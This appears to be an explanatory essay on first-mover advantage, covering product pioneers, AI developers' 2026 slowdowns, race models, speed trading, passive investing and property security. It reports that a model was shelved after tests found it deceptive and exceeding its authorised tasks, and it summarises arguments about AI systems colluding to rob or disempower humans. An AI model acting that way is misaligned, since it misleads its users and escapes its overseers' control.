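Early research found that pioneers had high average market shares, at about 30%. But it relied mainly on surveys of surviving firms, and in the main database 52% of firms called themselves pioneers. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) instead used magazines and books written when each market was new. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories and counted only the first firm to sell a product as its pioneer, whether or not that firm survived.

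The data were complete for 36 categories. The table compares the pioneers with the early leaders, the firms with the largest share when their markets began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Brand failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, or five years after them in categories that began after the Second World War. Chux sold disposable nappies from 1950, but Procter & Gamble came to lead the market after entering with Pampers in 1961. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, six years before IBM. Golder and Tellis concluded that commitment mattered more than speed, because the early leaders had spent heavily to build a mass market.

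The comparison is biased in favour of early leaders, because a firm had to succeed to become one. A fairer test compares pioneers with ordinary brands. With roughly ten brands in each category, a brand picked at random would lead about 10% of the time, and pioneers led 11% of the time. Going first apparently did little to improve a firm's chance of leading decades later. But Golder and Tellis measured market share, not profit, and a pioneer that had the market to itself for five years may have made a large profit before it lost the lead.

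It is also unclear whether a 47% failure rate is unusual. Golder and Tellis cite a consultancy's estimate that about a third of new products fail, and a study of Iowa newspapers in which the first paper in a town lasted about as long as the second.

Later research examined which markets favour pioneers. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes late firms that overtook a pioneer by finding a better position in the market, as Taster's Choice did to Maxim in freeze-dried coffee, or by innovating, as Gillette did in razors. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers did better where buyers cared most about variety and worse where they cared most about quality. Pioneers also had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology.

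Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy (2004), in *First In, First Out*, studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that pioneers survived for less time where network effects were stronger. Arthur's model implies the opposite, that network effects should protect a pioneer. Possibly customers wait to see which product others will choose, and the pioneer runs out of money in the meantime. Products that were more radical and technologically intensive, as AI surely is, were an exception.

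Markets can become more concentrated while their leaders keep changing. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues found that the largest firms' share of American sales rose in six broad sectors between 1982 and 2012. They think customers moved towards the most productive firms, though other economists blame weak competition policy. Either way, a top position became more valuable. Being first did not secure that position, though. Walmart, for example, overtook Sears.

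### The market for AI models

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot with a mass audience, in November 2022. Google's rival followed about four months later. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from just over 800 million a year earlier. Alphabet reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million. Both the first mover and the follower therefore grew by about half. ChatGPT's lead is larger than the gap between these figures, because many people who use an app once a month do not use it every week.

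Anthropic reached the front of the market even though it started selling its Claude models after ChatGPT became famous. Its stock market listing on 19 November 2026 was the largest on record and raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The lead among AI models can change within weeks. On 28 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of model ability. Three weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leaders.

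Customers can follow these changes fairly easily. Software developers can often replace one company's model with another's by changing a few lines of code, although they then need to test the program again. Chatbot users can open a different chatbot. The network effects that keep students on TikTok are weak here, because a friend's use of ChatGPT does little to improve one's own.

Customer lock-in and high training costs could make it harder for a slow AI company to catch up. An assistant that has learned its owner's habits over several years is harder to leave, and so is one that runs a company's accounts. Larger companies can also spread the cost of training over more users. A model that costs $5 billion to train works out at $50 per user with 100 million users and $5 with a billion. A company that falls behind for long enough to lose most of its customers may be unable to pay for the next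 model.

A short delay therefore does much less harm than a long absence. If a firm goes without the latest model for six weeks and wins a third fewer new customers during that time, it loses about 4% of a year's new customers. If it falls two years behind, it may lose its place among the firms that can afford to compete, and an open-weight model will probably match its product at a lower price.

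### The pauses of 2026

AI developers tried some restraint in 2026, which gives a little direct evidence of how it affects their competitive position. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, and it took second place on the index. The delay apparently set OpenAI back by weeks but did not lose the company its position.

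OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, just as makers of baby products have a commercial reason to make them safe. Customers don't want a deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions either, so this was an easy case for restraint.

Anthropic's delay is a harder test because the company slowed down before it had a faulty product to withdraw. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, in addition to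 dozens already moved, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Investors did not penalise Anthropic. Its shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, their highest close since the listing, according to the Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. That added about $190 billion to the company's market value in a day.

The rise does not show that investors rewarded restraint. The shares had begun recovering from a fall below their $83 offer price before the announcement, and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) cites a CNBC report that this was their second double-digit gain in a row. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and shares in security companies jumped. Alphabet, a direct rival, rose 7.4% the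 same day. Anthropic's shares had lost 9% in a single day the week before, as Moadel (2026) describes in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*. With swings that large, a two or three per cent loss from the pause would be undetectable. A large loss of confidence probably would have shown, but the shares were still climbing the next day, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

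Anthropic's delay did not affect the models already on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so customers had no reason to penalise the company. Their reaction will matter only if rivals release something clearly better while the next Claude is late, which could not happen before 2027. Rivals had only a few days to respond by early December, too few to tell whether they would speed up or slow down too.

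The delay may also have had less effect than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. It estimated that starting pretraining six weeks late would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate doesn't measure how much business Anthropic loses, but a delay that barely slows a company's research is unlikely to lose it much.

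Anthropic's other experiment could have a larger effect than the late start because it recurs with every model. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland estimates that this would delay automation of research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty.

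First-mover advantage in AI could become much stronger if each model speeds up work on its successor, because a company that is ahead would then improve faster than its rivals. Followers can copy a razor or buy access to a rival's chatbot to study it, but they cannot use a model that its owner keeps for its own research. A waiting period weakens this feedback, so a company that adopts one alone loses part of its lead each time it waits.

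### Why developers race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) sets out the Chicago model mentioned earlier, in which firms race to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Extra competitors lead each firm to invest more in speed and less in safety. Above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI will harm it more than help it.

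A small example shows how that can be rational. Suppose the winner earns 100 if its system is safe, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 500, including those that stayed out. A firm with no rivals would expect

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20

so it would not build the system. Now suppose nine others will build it whatever this firm does. If it stays out, it expects to lose 100. If it joins, and its presence doesn't change the risk, it has a one-in-ten chance of the prize and expects to lose 92. So it joins. Each of the ten firms expects to lose 92, when all of them would have lost nothing if nobody had raced.

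Restraint fares better in the model than in this example. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off (UChicago Harris, 2026). The restrained firm then gets back some of what it gives up. The model also implies that a government could help by backing a cautious developer of its own. Extra resources for each firm make the outcome safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

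*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) treats the race as a question of timing. Waiting is normally valuable because a firm learns more before it commits itself, but a rival who might get there first takes that value away. The paper concludes that the race will stop only if firms bear the cost of ruin themselves, and works out how much legal liability this would take. In the example above, joining remains worthwhile unless a winner would owe more than 400 after a catastrophe. A firm might well be bankrupt by then, and nobody could collect after a human extinction, so the threat works only if the firm must set the money aside or buy insurance beforehand.

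Neither model can be used to estimate how large the risks are, and both assume that being first is worth a great deal. If followers catch up quickly, as the record of most other products suggests, being first is worth less and there is less reason to race.

AI companies have started to talk about slowing down together. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI instead held that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on the industry to slow down and warning that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed the call,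 and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, though Goertzel doubts that the call was sincere.

An agreement to slow down would need enforcing. In June, Anthropic accepted that a pause would need the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Amodei has since proposed giving evaluators the same access as employees, which could let them do some of that verification.

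American rules would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a six-week delay set an American company back by a full six weeks, it would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. They disagree largely about how long safety will take. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. If so, restraint by American companies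 alone would not be enough.

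## Financial markets: speed races in trading and slow index investing

The shares that jumped after Anthropic announced its pause are traded on exchanges where computers compete to react first, often by margins of a few millionths of a second. Traders in these races need to be fast, but many of the people who own the shares have not placed an order for years and do not need to be.

### How news starts a race

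Most exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Firms called market makers post standing offers to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices, known as the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at £9.99 and to sell it at £10.01. The price of a closely related asset then jumps, and everyone can see that the share is now worth £10.10. The market maker tries to cancel its old offer, while other firms try to buy at £10.01 and make 9p a share. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. Economists call profiting from the outdated price latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a signal arrives.

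In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades near New York, both of which follow the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Their prices move together over an hour but not over a few milliseconds, so a firm that sees one price move can trade the other asset before its price catches up. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to profit from these opportunities, but they had become neither rarer nor smaller.

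A market maker often loses the race to react to news even if it is as fast as its rivals. If six equally fast firms react, the market maker is trying to cancel its offer while the other five are trying to buy, so it loses five times out of six. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives the general probability of losing as (N − 1)/N for N firms. A slower market maker loses every time. Market makers cover these losses by widening the spread, so everyone who trades with them pays a little more.

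*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes trading firms' spending on speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Firms that don't buy faster equipment lose profits to rivals that do, so they all buy it and the extra profit from being faster disappears. The spending includes microwave links between cities, undersea cables and rooftop space near the exchanges.

### What the races are worth

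An exchange's ordinary records omit the losers of these races because failed orders don't change the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that the London Stock Exchange received concerning 350 large companies during nine weeks of 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. It counts a race when several firms tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment and some of them failed.

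Shares in the average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the fastest loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six trading firms won 82% of the races.

In speed races between traders, a lead of a hundred-thousandth of a second nearly always wins, though about 4% of the time small irregularities in the exchange's computers let the slightly later message through first. The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets.

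For investors, the races act like a tax of about half a basis point (0.005%) on trading. A person who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50p. A fund that trades a tenth of its holdings each year pays about 50p a year for every £100,000 it manages. These estimates use 2015 data, so the margins of victory are probably smaller now, but the tax would have to be far larger to matter to somebody who seldom trades.

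The races mainly hurt whoever leaves an offer standing. Firms outside the top six posted 58% of the offers taken in races but took only a fifth of them. Slow would have the same problem if it offered its copper mine at a fixed price and left the offer open while it deliberated. If the price of copper jumped, the quickest buyer could get the mine for less than it was worth. If Slow kept the mine instead, it would gain from the rise.

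### Removing the reward for speed

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and fill them at the single price where supply meets demand.

In the example above, if the news arrives halfway through the interval, the market maker has 50 milliseconds to cancel its offer. A rival that is 10 microseconds faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds, one ten-thousandth of the interval. Even then, the buyers have to outbid each other. If one offers £10.05, another can profit by offering £10.06, and so on until the price is close to £10.10. The market maker then sells at roughly the right price, so it can charge a narrower spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would make trading 17%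 cheaper for investors.

Batch auctions also have a drawback, because no new price can form until the next auction. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) notes that even traders in a hurry have to wait. Aldridge explains that long intervals leave prices out of date and very short ones bring back some of the speed race, so the best interval is somewhere in between.

Taiwan provides the best test, though the change there went in the opposite direction. In March 2020, its stock exchange switched from matching orders in auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared Taiwan's 100 largest companies with South Korean ones, because the two countries responded to the pandemic in similar ways. After the switch, market makers lost more to traders who took their out-of-date offers, and trading became more expensive, mostly in the busiest shares. Some measures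 of price accuracy improved and others got worse.

Others read the same event more favourably. Aldridge cites a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced, but faster traders captured more of the gains and individuals lost more in the smaller shares. *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*, an article by the trading firm Citadel Securities published by the World Federation of Exchanges, also favours continuous trading, the system in which the firm makes its money. The studies disagree about trading costs, but both suggest that continuous trading suits the fastest firms.

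Trading volume rose after the switch, and exchanges earn money from volume. Indriawan and colleagues think this helps explain why so few exchanges have adopted batch auctions. These auctions have become more common in Europe, where *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* reports that trade moved from continuous markets towards various kinds of auction between 2022 and 2025. But according to Aldridge, an earlier review by the European regulator found that 99.9% of orders in such auctions copied their prices from elsewhere, so the auctions still depended on continuous markets.

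An exchange can also keep the race but sell the right to go first. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, studied Arbitrum, a blockchain that began to auction this right. After the change, it had fewer of the duplicate orders that traders send to improve their chances, and earned more, compared with similar networks. Slow traders still lose, but the winner pays the platform instead of spending that money on outracing rivals.

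### An investor who decides nothing

Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, explains why most shareholders can ignore speed races in trading. He calls an investor passive if she holds every security in a market in proportion to its value, so a company that makes up 3% of the market makes up 3% of her portfolio. Every other investor is active.

Suppose a market has two companies, Alpha, worth $600, and Beta, worth $400. Passive investors own 30% of each. The rest belongs to two active investors. Ann thinks Alpha will do better and puts all her $350 into it. Ben holds $280 of Beta and $70 of Alpha. During the year, Alpha rises by 20% and Beta falls by 5%, so the market rises from $1,000 to $1,100.

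| | Start | End | Return | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive investors | $300 | $330 | 10% | 30%, then 30% |
| Ann | $350 | $420 | 20% | 35%, then 38% |
| Ben | $350 | $350 | 0% | 35%, then 32% |
| Both active investors | $700 | $770 | 10% | 70%, then 70% |

All of Ann's gain in share came from Ben. The passive investors kept their 30% share without making a decision or knowing anything about either company.

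The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let m be the market's return, p the passive investors' share and a the average return on actively managed money. The market's return is the weighted average of what the two groups earn, and passive investors earn m by definition, so

m = p × m + (1 − p) × a

and therefore a = m. Active investors have to pay for research and trading, so after costs their average return must be lower. If Ann and Ben's costs come to 1% of what they started with and the passive investors' to 0.1%, the groups end the year with returns of 9% and 9.9%. If this went on for 30 years and nobody added or withdrew money, the passive investors' share of all the investors' wealth would grow from 30% to about 35%.

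This result strongly favours slow owners. Even with the best AI in the world, Ann can win only from Ben while the passive investors don't trade. If Ben bought the index too, she would have nobody left to beat. Investors who hold the whole market also avoid the delay formula's penalty for idle capital, because their money stays invested while they think.

### How active funds are doing

Recent results mostly fit this pattern. In the first half of 2026, 67% of active funds that buy large American companies did worse than the S&P 500, down from 79% in 2025 (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*). Morningstar (2026) found that just over 40% of active funds both survived the year to June and beat their average passive rival.

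Active funds are less likely to beat passive ones over longer periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026) reports that one in four active funds survived and beat the passive alternative over ten years. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies, one in twenty did. Two thirds of the funds in that category twenty years ago have since closed, and fewer than 1% beat the index over the whole period.

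Sharpe's claim is about the average dollar, so counting the funds that beat their index doesn't quite test it. In some categories most funds win. For example, only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed their index in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with Sharpe's arithmetic, because funds can hold shares from outside their index and can also gain at the expense of other active investors, such as individuals trading from home.

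Fees don't explain all of the losses either. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 67% of institutional accounts in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees. That can happen when the shares of a few giant companies rise the most. Most portfolios hold less of them than the index does and fall a little behind, while a few hold more and finish far ahead.

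Savers have shifted towards index funds, which held 19% of the money in American long-term funds in 2010 and 52% at the end of 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute's *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026). By June 2026 the share was 53.7%, or $21.9 trillion (Investment Company Institute, 2026). The average annual fee of an equity mutual fund fell from 0.99% in 2000 to 0.40% in 2025, according to the institute's *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026).

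These figures overstate how passive the market is, because pension funds, hedge funds and individuals own most shares in other ways. Index funds that invest in American companies held only 19% of the American stock market's value at the end of 2025.

### New shares and companies nobody can buy

An owner who buys the whole market, lets AI systems compete and decides later what the money is for can still end up with a smaller share of the market if she never trades. Sharpe's argument does not cover this case, because it assumes a fixed set of securities over a single period and sets new listings aside in a footnote. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, calculates that if an investor had bought every listed American share and never traded again, her share of the market would have fallen to about 60% of its original size within ten years, or by about 5% a year.

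Much of this loss is in percentage ownership, not money. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and sells 25 new ones at the same price. Somebody with ten shares still has $100, but she now owns 8% of the company instead of 10%. To keep 10%, she has to buy two and a half of the new shares, perhaps with her dividends, which Pedersen's inactive investor did not reinvest. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing. If AI companies keep raising money on that scale, a slow owner will have to keep saving to maintain her percentage, although she still won't need to choose between companies.

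Index funds buy the new shares automatically, but they pay more for them because index changes are announced in advance, so fast traders can buy first and sell to the funds later. Pedersen cites a 2011 estimate that a company's shares rose by an average of 8.8% between the announcement that it would join the S&P 500 and the day it did, while the shares of companies leaving the index fell by 15.1%. This cost S&P 500 index investors at least 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year. At a cost of 0.25 points a year, an investor keeps 97.5% of her share after ten years and 88% after fifty.

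Index funds pay a real penalty for trading predictably, though it is smaller than the fees many active funds charge. Pedersen works for AQR, which manages money actively, so he has an interest in finding such costs. He still calls low-cost index funds one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance and thinks most individuals do well to use them.

Private companies are a bigger gap for index investors. Pedersen points out that no investor can demand a share of every private deal on the same terms as everyone else, so nobody can hold private companies passively. Judging by the size of Anthropic's gain on 30 November, the company was already worth roughly $1.1 trillion at its offer price. Ordinary index investors had missed nearly all of that growth, apart from gains through listed companies, such as Amazon and Alphabet, that had bought stakes early.

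Suppose public companies make up 80% of all business wealth and grow by 10% a year, while private ones make up 20% and grow by 30%. A passive investor owns 1% of every public company, which is 0.8% of the total. After five years she still owns 1% of every public company, but her share of the total has fallen by about a fifth, to 0.63%, even though she matched the index. By Sharpe's arithmetic, a passive investor keeps her share only of the market she can buy, so slow investors are safest if the companies that gain most from AI sell shares to the public early.

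### Who sets the prices

Index investors also rely on others to check whether a company deserves its price, since they buy it only because it is in the index. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot reflect all available information if it is costly to gather. If they did, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would, and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices therefore have to be wrong often enough for the investors who do the research to recover its cost.

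Pedersen imagines a market in which every investor is passive. Anybody could list a worthless company, and all investors would automatically buy a slice of it. After enough bankruptcies, people would stop buying new shares and good companies couldn't raise money. He doesn't expect this to happen, because bargains become easier to find as active investors leave, which draws some of them back. But he expects the hidden cost of passive investing to grow if most investors become passive.

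*How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, by Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche, finds that when some investors stop reacting to prices, the remaining active investors react more strongly but make up for only about two thirds of the change. As a result, a given purchase moves a share's price further than it used to.

If AI makes research much cheaper, a smaller group of active investors could keep prices about as accurate as they are now. But slow investors would then depend on prices set by a few fast AI systems, and could not easily tell if those systems made the same mistake.

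Passive investors avoided some, but not all, of the losses in technology shares in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% in a day, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A fund that tracked the Nasdaq passed the whole fall on to its investors, but one that held only chip makers would have done much worse.

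But a passive investor in the whole market did no worse than the average active one. Everyone who sold during the fall sold to someone else, so for each seller who escaped a later drop, a buyer suffered it. A slow owner is in more danger if she has to sell in November to pay her bills, because she then misses any later recovery as well.

### Owning shares without casting votes

Investors can keep their share of wealth without keeping their share of control. Shareholders elect a company's directors, but when people own shares through a fund, the fund's managers usually cast the votes. According to the Investment Company Institute, the five largest fund companies managed 58% of the money in American mutual funds and exchange-traded funds at the end of 2025, up from 35% in 2005.

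In the year to June 2025, shareholders of the 3,000 largest American companies voted on 26,106 proposals, 98% of which came from the companies' own managers. The average fund voted on more than 1,600, or about six every working day. Funds supported management's proposals 92% of the time and shareholders' proposals 25% of the time. Most of management's proposals were routine, such as uncontested director elections, so this high support does not prove that the funds were careless. But savers who together own a fifth of the market through index funds have little say in those votes.

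Some founders also keep shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, owns well under a fifth of Meta but controls more than half of its votes, so the other shareholders could not outvote him on AI policy even if they all agreed.

Speed matters little in shareholder votes, because companies normally announce them weeks in advance. If funds let savers give voting instructions, an AI adviser could read 1,600 proposals and vote as a saver would wish. But shareholders vote on only a few questions a year, while managers make thousands of decisions in between. A slow owner can keep a claim on the profits of a company run entirely by AI and still have no influence over what it does. Her claim also depends on courts and governments continuing to recognise it.

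### A fund that refuses some investments

Slow owners can hold the whole market, but restrained owners leave some of it out. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil and gas revenue, is probably the best-measured example of a restrained owner. It has around $2 trillion and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It stays close to an index, but it refuses to hold companies that make tobacco or certain weapons, or that depend heavily on coal. It can also exclude companies for their conduct, such as serious violations of human rights.

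The central bank, which manages the fund, regularly compares its equity index with the same index before exclusions. Since 2006 the exclusions have lowered the annual return by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Excluding whole industries such as tobacco lowered returns, while excluding companies for bad conduct raised them slightly. At a loss of 0.04 points a year, the fund would keep 98% of its share after fifty years.

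The size of such a loss is easy to work out. If the excluded companies make up a fraction w of the market, an investor who leaves them out gives up

w × (their return − the return on everything else)

each year. With w at 2% and a gap of two percentage points, that comes to 0.04 points. Norway's restraint has been cheap because the companies it refuses are a small part of the market and have not done enormously better than the rest. It tells us little about what it would cost to refuse a large and fast-growing industry.

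In August 2025 the fund excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar and five Israeli banks over their links to abuses in the occupied Palestinian territories. The US State Department said it was very troubled by the decision. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, then warned that the same rules could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet provide services to the Israeli government. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament voted to suspend new ethical exclusions while experts reviewed the rules.

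Suppose the three companies make up a tenth of the market and earn ten percentage points a year more than everything else, as they might if AI does what their investors hope. Leaving them out would cost the fund one percentage point a year, about 25 times as much as the exclusions have cost so far. Like the earlier investor who earned a point less than everyone else, the fund would keep only about 61% of its share after fifty years. If AI shares did worse than the rest, as chip makers did that autumn, leaving them out would make the fund richer.

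The dispute was about more than money, since Norway also had to consider the reaction of an ally it depends on for defence. A private saver selling the same shares would not have had to do so. When a state shows a small restraint in one area, it can face pressure in another, and the return figures don't include the effects of that pressure.

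## Secure property and the freedom to wait

Norway's parliament could send its ethical rules to experts for review because nobody was about to seize the fund in the meantime. Slow relies on the same protection when it takes its time. The argument that it can afford to wait goes like this:

1. Nobody can take Slow's holding.
2. The holding earns the going return while Slow's people deliberate.
3. Their judgment stays sound, so they use the holding well once they have decided.

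Investors who own the whole market earn close to the going return, minus what they lose on new shares and private companies. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that this will get easier because everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), expect large investors to keep earning higher returns because they can buy into fast-growing private firms.

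It is harder to judge whether the holding is secure, meaning that its owner can keep it without continuing to win contests for it. Insecurity penalises Slow if the losses fall mainly on owners who are slow or who contribute nothing, and some people expect advanced AI to make them fall that way. If bandits instead took 1% of everybody's wealth each year, the relative shares of Slow and Fast would not change.

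### Why machines might respect property

In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argues that people should care less about whether future machines share their values than about whether those machines obey the law. He compares the arrival of very capable machines to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she mainly needs her new neighbours to respect her property. If machines keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in the new world, if not a central one.

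In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson separates the fear that rich strangers will outbid us from the fear that they will rob us. Strangers may outbid us for a sea view, but this need not threaten anyone's survival, because modest savings and secure property could support many descendants. Most horses could not earn their keep once cars arrived, but they had no savings to live on. Robbery is a more serious danger. Hanson argues that people have reduced it over the last few centuries mainly by finding better ways to make commitments and monitor each other, and that these depend little on sympathy or shared values.

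*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why machines strong enough to rob people might still leave them alone. Law works like a promise by a very large group to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. A machine that tries to rob a minority has to persuade most of the group to break that promise, and any machine it approaches may report the plan. Suppose 100 machines have equal power, a plot needs 51 of them, and each one approached has a 10% chance of reporting it. The plotter has to approach 50 others, and the chance that none of them reports it is about 0.5%. If five machines share all the power equally, the plotter needs only two others, and the chance that neither reports it is 81%.

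Plotters also have to consider whether they will be robbed next. Suppose 51 of the 100 machines rob the other 49, then 26 of the 51 rob the rest, and so on until two are left, and each robbery destroys a tenth of the remaining wealth. The first robbery makes each of the 51 about three quarters richer. But if none of them can tell who will be in later majorities, each can expect to end up, on average, with 6% less than it had before the first robbery.

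This protection is weaker if the robbers have an obvious place to stop. Machines that rob only humans might expect the robberies to end there, because no equally clear line divides the machines from one another. Separate laws for humans and machines would therefore be dangerous, while trade, friendship and a wide variety of machines and human-machine hybrids would blur the line. Hanson likewise wants people and machines to live intermingled under the same institutions. Even then, copies of a single AI model might be a problem, since each could guess what the others would do without contacting them, and the copies might act like one machine.

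Machines also have more reason to uphold the law if it protects them. Salib and Goldstein (2026, Virginia Law Review) argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do best to disempower or destroy the other permanently, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose giving AIs some rights that corporations already have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property. An AI with savings would have something to lose if the courts stopped working.

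Those rights would also let AIs build up fortunes, and people could lose most of their share of wealth without anyone stealing from them. If AIs began with 1% of all wealth and earned returns two percentage points a year higher than people did, they would own about 7% after a century and 80% after three.

### Owners whom nobody needs

Kulveit and colleagues think governments have treated people well largely because they needed them for taxes, labour and military service. This need gave rulers reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do either. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a revolt. Automated forces would remove both limits.

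The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get much of their money from sources such as oil instead of from their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states depend less on their people and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. But Norway has stayed a democracy with secure property, although it earns a great deal from oil. It was a democracy before it found the oil, so good institutions may be able to last even after a state loses some of the need for its people that helped create them. Norway still needs its workers, however, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would last if that need disappeared.

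David Duvenaud, who wrote the paper with Kulveit, discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He also doubted that governments would let citizens use AI to organise really effective protests. Slow's AI might be able to defend the copper mine against every commercial rival but have orders not to help Slow resist the government that taxes it.

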